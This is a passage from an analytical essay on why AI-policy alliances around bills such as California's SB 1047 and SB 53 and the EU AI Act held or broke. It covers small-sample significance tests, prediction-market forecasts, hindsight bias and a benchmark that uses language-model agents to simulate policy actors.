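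Threats have often brought organisations together in other movements, but there is less evidence that partners separate once a threat disappears. Van Dyke and Amos cite a good example from Heaney and Rojas. Many Democrats left the American movement against the Iraq war after their party won the White House, because they had seen Republican leadership as the problem, and an anti-war coalition dissolved. That coalition lapsed, whereas Trahan is still pursuing the bill and has changed its terms.

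One AI policy alliance broke while the threat was growing. Anthropic's critics cited the attack on Hugging Face as a reason to reject the company's draft, though the attack should have united people worried about catastrophe.

Ted Cruz's exemptions for children and artists are the only clear separate deal, and the result was mixed. Blackburn accepted the offer, but the child-safety groups attacked it. Shared ideology may explain why the deal went to Blackburn, since she and Cruz were both Republican senators. The Public Welfare Foundation's review cites an experiment-like finding, by Laroze and colleagues, that coalition members offered better terms to people who shared their ideology.

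In two of the breaks, and in one alliance that held, the partners had not worked together before. Research on other movements makes a much stronger case for the importance of earlier ties than the AI cases do. Van Dyke and Amos write that the importance of "bridge builders", people with ties to several organisations, "cannot be overstated". Past collaboration and the connections of five activists explain which groups joined Win Without War, a coalition against the invasion of Iraq. But this is evidence about who joins, and a partner can know its allies well and still leave, as Anthropic did.

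What partners do together may matter more than whether they have met. A network of unions and environmental groups in Wisconsin lasted ten years, partly because the unions supplied staff and a means of communication. Its members came to support one another on issues where they had previously taken no position. It collapsed when those resources declined, ideological differences surfaced and communication failed. An interfaith coalition in the same review held sessions where its grassroots supporters could question anyone who had acted on its behalf. SB 53's supporters had nothing similar, and Anthropic showed its draft only to congressional offices.

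### How little eleven cases can prove

Four of the eleven tested alliances had an unequal cost, and all four were among the six that broke. If unequal cost had nothing to do with whether an alliance broke, chance would produce this pattern about 4.5 per cent of the time, since 15 of the 330 ways to choose four alliances from eleven take all four from the six that broke. This calculation is a one-sided Fisher's exact test, which statisticians use for samples too small for other methods.

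The same calculation for each condition, counting "unclear" as "no", gives these results:

| Condition | Present in breaks (of 6) | Present in holds (of 5) | Probability by chance of a contrast at least this strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different core beliefs | 6 | 4 | 0.45 |
| Harder text | 3 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Unequal cost | 4 | 0 | 0.045 |
| Weaker opponent | 1 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Separate deal | 1 | 1 | 0.82 |
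| No joint work | 2 | 1 | 0.58 |

The probability that a condition would by chance be present in every break and in no hold is 1 in 462, about 0.002. None of the six conditions has a probability close to that low.

Unequal cost narrowly passes the conventional threshold of 0.05, with a p-value of 0.045, but there are good reasons not to trust the result. Testing six conditions gives six chances of finding a coincidence, and the usual crude correction, which multiplies the p-value by six, raises it to 0.27. The result also depends on two debatable decisions about Anthropic. Counting its endorsement of SB 53 as an unequal cost that it accepted raises the uncorrected p-value to 0.18, and counting its opposition to the moratorium as well raises it to 0.39.

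The test also assumes that the cases are independent, and they aren't. Encode took part in at least four of them and the Future of Life Institute in several, and Blackburn's deal and the organisations' refusal of it are part of the same event. A more cautious count would leave out Trahan's provisional break and the two RAISE sponsors, and treat the sponsors of SB 1047 and SB 53 as one alliance, since the bills shared two of their three sponsors.

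That leaves five breaks and three holds. Even a condition that predicted all eight outcomes would have a 1 in 56 probability of doing so by chance, about 0.018, or 0.11 after correcting for six attempts. Unequal cost was present in every break except Blackburn's and in none of the holds. There are 70 ways to choose four alliances out of eight, and five of them fall entirely within the breaks, so the probability of this pattern by chance is 5 in 70, about 0.071. With so few cases, one exception is enough to put the result above the conventional 0.05 threshold, even before any correction.

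Simple errors could do as much damage. Chun and colleagues list OpenAI among the supporters of SB 1047, although the company opposed it. Someone who relied on their list would have counted one break too few. People who classify past episodes also know how each one ended, so they tend to look harder for a cause where there was a break.

The record is also short. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) recommend studying a policy process for ten years or more, and the oldest of these alliances, the European campaign, began in 2022. "Held" therefore means only that an alliance had survived the decisions it had faced so far. SB 53's supporters appear in the table twice because their alliance had held in December 2025, but ten months later some of them were arguing in public over whether Congress should override the law they had won.

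## Could the breaks have been foreseen

Someone can correctly forecast whether an alliance will divide, when it will divide or which partner will leave, and still be wrong about the other two. In May 2023 a reader of the extinction statement could reasonably have guessed that its signatories would disagree over legislation, but not that they would do so over a Californian bill in August 2024, with OpenAI opposing it and Anthropic giving it guarded support.

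### The predictions made before 2023

The texts published before 2023 supported nine predictions that events could refute. By early December 2026 they had fared as follows.

| Prediction | Evidence so far | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Riker, 1962: sponsors who are sure of winning drop concessions they no longer need | Trahan dropped the ceiling after the elections, but Wiener kept making concessions after a 32–1 vote because he needed the governor | Mixed |
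| ACF founders, 1988–93: allies and basic disagreements last about a decade | Campaigning groups have mostly kept both, but for only three years | Too early |
| ACF founders, 1988–93: partners give up details before principles | EU negotiators settled the compute threshold in days, and SB 53's sponsors gave up audits and large fines | Mostly right |
| ACF founders, 1993: companies change position more readily than campaigning groups | Three of the six breaks came from AI companies or their owners, and none from a campaigning group | Right |
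| Sabatier and Brasher, 1993: vague consensus gives way to distinct coalitions | The pause letter's signatories went separate ways, but the European campaign held from open letters to a law | Mixed |
| Schlager, 1995: large alliances with unequal costs and no monitoring do not last | The pause letter fits, and no alliance of this kind has lasted for years | Right so far |
| Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith, 1999: a powerful opponent unites partners and, by extension, its retreat divides them | The moratorium united its opponents, but SB 53's supporters stayed together against weaker opposition | Half right |
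| Stix and Maas, 2021: the camps can cooperate, and specific agreements achieve more than broad ones | Joint work helped win model rules in Europe, while the 2023 letters produced no pause and no law | Mostly right |
| Stix and Maas, 2021: failures often come from a question the partners never discussed | The moratorium's opponents had not settled their price for preemption, but Anthropic had stated its preference for federal rules in 2024 | Mixed |

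The table probably makes the theories look better than they should, because none of them was written with an AI bill in mind and a general claim is easier to satisfy than a specific one.

The most successful prediction was about who would leave, but it identifies only a type of partner. Among the signers of the 2023 extinction statement, it would have pointed to Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, because their companies would have to obey any safety law. It would clearly have been wrong about Amodei.

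None of the nine predictions covers the timing of a break. The legislative calendar would have been a better guide. France, Germany and Italy circulated their paper 18 days before the last trilogue, OpenAI sent its letter a week before the Assembly voted, and Blackburn made her deal two days before the Senate voted. Trahan published her revision 16 days after the elections. But neither alliance broke when California's legislature weakened SB 53 twice in its last weeks and New York's governor rewrote the RAISE Act, so the calendar shows when a break is most likely, but not whether one will happen.

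Stix and Maas also claimed that the trade-offs dividing the near-term and long-term camps were "often exaggerated" and need not prevent them from working together. This claim has held up better than the public quarrels of 2023 would suggest, because none of the six breaks divided the two camps. Musk undercut the other signatories of the pause letter, three governments turned against a position they had shared with the rest of the Council, and Anthropic fell out with people who shared its fear of catastrophe.

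The division between the camps did its damage earlier, by preventing alliances from forming. The "Stochastic Parrots" authors refused to sign the pause letter, and DAIR and the AI Now Institute were not listed as supporters of either California bill. Stix and Maas also misjudged where agreement would be easiest. They listed norms for publishing AI research first among promising subjects, but the argument over open weights became one of the longest in the field.

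### Forecasts made during the episodes

The clearest numerical forecasts concern the veto of SB 1047. Manifold is a site where people bet play money on future events. While Newsom was deciding, traders in its market *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* gave a 77 per cent chance of a veto, 17 per cent of his signing the bill and 6 per cent of its becoming law without his signature.

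That forecast was not obvious at the time. In the online discussion *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto SB1047?*, one participant asked what evidence, apart from a Manifold prediction-market price, put the chance of a veto above the base rate of 15 per cent. Another answered that Newsom wanted to be president and so cared more about national politics than the state's legislators did. In May, Newsom had also equivocated when asked about the bill, an early sign reported by KQED, a Californian public broadcaster.

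A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the probability and the result, so that 0 is perfect. The Manifold price scores about 0.05, a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25, and the base rate alone scores 0.72. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* suggested, unlike the Manifold price, that the bill would become law, which was a natural expectation if governors sign most bills that reach them.

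Forecasters elsewhere were less certain. The forecasting site Metaculus opened its own question, *Will California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), on 6 August, before the Assembly had voted, and 118 people took part. Their combined forecast scored 19.9, on a scale where a constant forecast of 50 per cent scores 0 and a correct forecast made with certainty scores 100. A steady forecast of 57 per cent against the bill would have scored about the same. In one real-money market, 519 traders made $554,000 of trades, according to Struct, which tracks such markets.

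These markets were about whether the bill would become law. Newsom had never joined the alliance behind it, so his veto was not a break, and a correct forecast of the veto did not indicate whether OpenAI would oppose the bill or Anthropic would come to support it. The following year's market was also much less informative. At one point traders in Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* put the chance at 52 per cent. Fewer than 20 people had traded in it when Manifold settled it as a yes on 4 October.

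The nearest thing to an advance warning about a particular partner came in the spring of 2023, when critics of the pause letter suspected that some signatories wanted OpenAI to wait while they caught up. Musk was an obvious suspect, and he launched xAI that July, though the critics had not predicted a new company.

Charlie Bullock made a more precise forecast in June 2026. He expected most of the AI safety community to support, or stop opposing, a federal bill that overrode only the state laws it replaced. The response to the FRONTIER Act a month later largely matched his forecast, though Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected.

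At least as many predictions were wrong. In November 2023 Kai Zenner, who was close to the negotiations, said that when he walked out of the failed meeting he would have given the EU AI Act at most a 10 per cent chance. The institutions agreed on it within a month. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander called Nancy Pelosi's opposition to SB 1047 "the biggest surprise". He also admitted that a year earlier he would have said the left would never accept an alliance with people like him.

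After the veto, some of the bill's supporters warned companies that people hostile to technology would write the next bill and make it much harsher. But AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* described the next bill, SB 53, as the "weaker sequel". Astral Codex Ten joked that Newsom's search for better regulation would never succeed, but he signed SB 53 a year later. In the comments on Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?*, one trader predicted that powerful interests would get another veto next time, but they got a milder law instead. Most of these forecasters were writing within days of a setback and expected it to continue.

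Dean Ball was more accurate in expecting something sensible to emerge if people pursued the parts of SB 1047 one at a time. One of those parts, transparency, became the core of SB 53. His worry that AI safety might become another left-wing cause was less accurate, since the 2025 alliance against the moratorium included 17 Republican governors.

### Why the breaks look predictable now

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments on what is now called hindsight bias, the tendency to think, after learning how something turned out, that it had been likely all along. In one of them, students read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible outcomes. Fischhoff told one group nothing about how the war had ended. He told each of four other groups that a different outcome had occurred, so most of those students believed something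 false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the account. These are the average answers:

| Outcome | Probability from students told nothing | Probability from students told that this outcome occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

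Students rated whichever outcome they had heard about as more probable, whether or not it was true. In two further experiments, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, or to guess how people who did not know it had answered. They still gave the outcome too high a probability, so trying to ignore what one knows does not help much.

OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is also easy to explain in hindsight, but that doesn't show it was predictable. If OpenAI had backed the bill and Anthropic had fought it, that would have been easy to explain too, since Altman had proposed AI licensing to the Senate and Anthropic had objected in July 2024 to the state enforcing safety standards before any harm had occurred.

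Differences in core beliefs were a weak predictor of a break among these eleven alliances. Partners differed in this way in ten of them, and six of those ten broke (60 per cent), compared with six of all eleven (55 per cent). Someone who studied only the famous failures might overrate these differences as a warning sign, because they were present in all six alliances that broke.

Even 55 per cent is probably too high. Journalists write about quarrels, and an alliance that sends three joint letters and then quietly stops attracts little attention, so the record probably omits some alliances that held. Successful forecasters are also a selected group, because if a hundred commentators each name a different future defector, one of them will look prophetic. The only fair test is a forecast written down before the event, with a date and a probability.

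### Simulating the actors

In September 2026, Le, Bui and colleagues tried to make forecasts about policy actors testable with *GPS-BENCH*. They collected 1,233 laws, bills and other policy documents, and compiled a record for each actor in a policy dispute from votes, lobbying disclosures, company filings and other public sources. They then asked language models to predict whether a measure would pass, whom it would affect, and whether it would help or harm them.

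They compared a single model that saw the whole situation with a set of agents, each of which played one actor and in some versions exchanged messages with the others. Any training used measures from before 2024 and the tests used later ones. For the main tests, human annotators had coded the correct answers from cited evidence, or the answers came from official records. The scores below run from 0 to 1:

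- **Whether a measure passes.** The single model scored 0.80 from the bill alone and 0.89 when it also saw the events leading up to it. Guessing from the jurisdiction alone scored 0.86.
- **Whom it affects.** An untrained model scored 0.39, and a smaller model trained on the records scored 0.62.
- **Whether it helps or harms them.** The single model scored 0.77. Separate agents scored 0.65, rising to 0.70 after three rounds of messages.
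- **What each actor does.** Models chose from 15 actions, including support, oppose and lobby. The best scored 0.25, and always answering "comply" scored 0.12.

The last result matters most for predicting a break, and it is the weakest.

Le and colleagues also let agents choose partners and propose joint action to them. They counted a coalition only when two agents proposed to each other without seeing the other's proposal. Across 15 measures the agents made 74 proposals, of which 14 matched, forming seven coalitions. One was between the Anthropic and OpenAI agents on SB 1047.

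The real companies took different sides on the bill, so the coalition was wrong as a forecast of who would stand together. It might still reflect something the companies had in common, such as a preference in principle for federal rules. Le and colleagues do not report what the two agents proposed, so nobody can check this. They say a matched pair shows a shared interest and "not a contract". That caution is reasonable, but it makes the pairing very hard to refute.

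Another of the seven coalitions, between Anthropic and California's governor on SB 53, fits events better: Anthropic endorsed the bill and Newsom signed it. Le and colleagues examined a third coalition in detail, between NVIDIA and Microsoft on a public programme that gives researchers computing power. NVIDIA promised $30 million and Microsoft $20 million, but they were two of six firms that made separate commitments to the government, and they had not struck a deal with each other.

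The agents also rarely changed position, which is a serious weakness in a tool for predicting breaks. In a simulation of the 2022 American chip export controls, they did so once in 370 opportunities with one model and 13 times in 390 with another. The coalitions they formed depended heavily on the instructions. None of 77 included both American and Chinese actors, but 37 of 72 did after the researchers told each agent to include a rival. The researchers acknowledge that public records capture lobbying and official statements better than private negotiation. Anthropic's draft bill, for example, circulated privately before Politico reported it.

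The tests also can't rule out that the models remembered the outcomes. When Le and colleagues questioned the models about outcomes from 2023 onwards, every model recalled some of them, including one whose training data supposedly ended in 2021. An earlier version of the system gave a 35 per cent chance to a bill whose description closely matches SB 1047, and 27 per cent to the ten-year moratorium. Both failed, but those outcomes may have been in the model's training data. Le and colleagues will have a better test after the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when they can score 68 dated predictions they have kept about pending measures.

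### What partners could do with a forecast

Even a rough forecast can help partners decide how to work together. They could write down the terms on which each may leave, agree on the second step before taking the first, or limit the alliance to one aim with an end date. The evidence for all three comes from a handful of episodes, not experiments.

Anthropic has twice published something like exit terms. In July 2024 it listed the changes that would win its support for SB 1047, Wiener made many of them, and its position shifted as it had said it would. In June 2026 it wrote that it would accept preemption only alongside strong federal rules. The condition did not prevent the dispute that October, but Alex Bores could use it to argue that the company's own draft fell short. A promise to show partners any text before giving it to legislators would have helped more, since critics learned of the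 draft from the press. However, an opponent can also learn from published terms how to win a partner over with concessions.

If the moratorium's opponents had tried in June 2025 to agree on what federal law they would accept, their disagreement would have come out a year earlier. The state legislators' association and Amodei would probably have given different answers. But the question might also have split the alliance days before the Senate vote. The clean food campaign that Haydu describes grew partly because nobody made its members agree on their reasons. A compromise is to record the disagreement without resolving it. The 2023 brief on general-purpose AI, written by eight people, states that they had deeper concerns about the Act and were setting them aside, and the European campaign held together. That is one case, and other alliances held together without recording their disagreements.

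An end date makes an alliance easier to join and easier to leave without a quarrel. The coming Senate vote gave the campaign against the moratorium an end date. The six months proposed in the pause letter did not restrain Musk, since the pause never began. A deadline also lets opponents wait an alliance out, and short alliances may never build the shared staff and habits that kept the Wisconsin network of unions and environmental groups together for ten years.

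A short alliance that achieves its aim has not failed. Stix and Maas recommended their agreements as a stopgap, and the Teamsters and the Institute for Family Studies had no further obligation to each other once the Senate had removed the moratorium. Partners in such an alliance have more reason to ask whether one of them could later undo their shared win than whether the alliance will last. SB 53 became law in September 2025, and thirteen months later one of its supporters was showing Congress a bill that would have overridden most of it.
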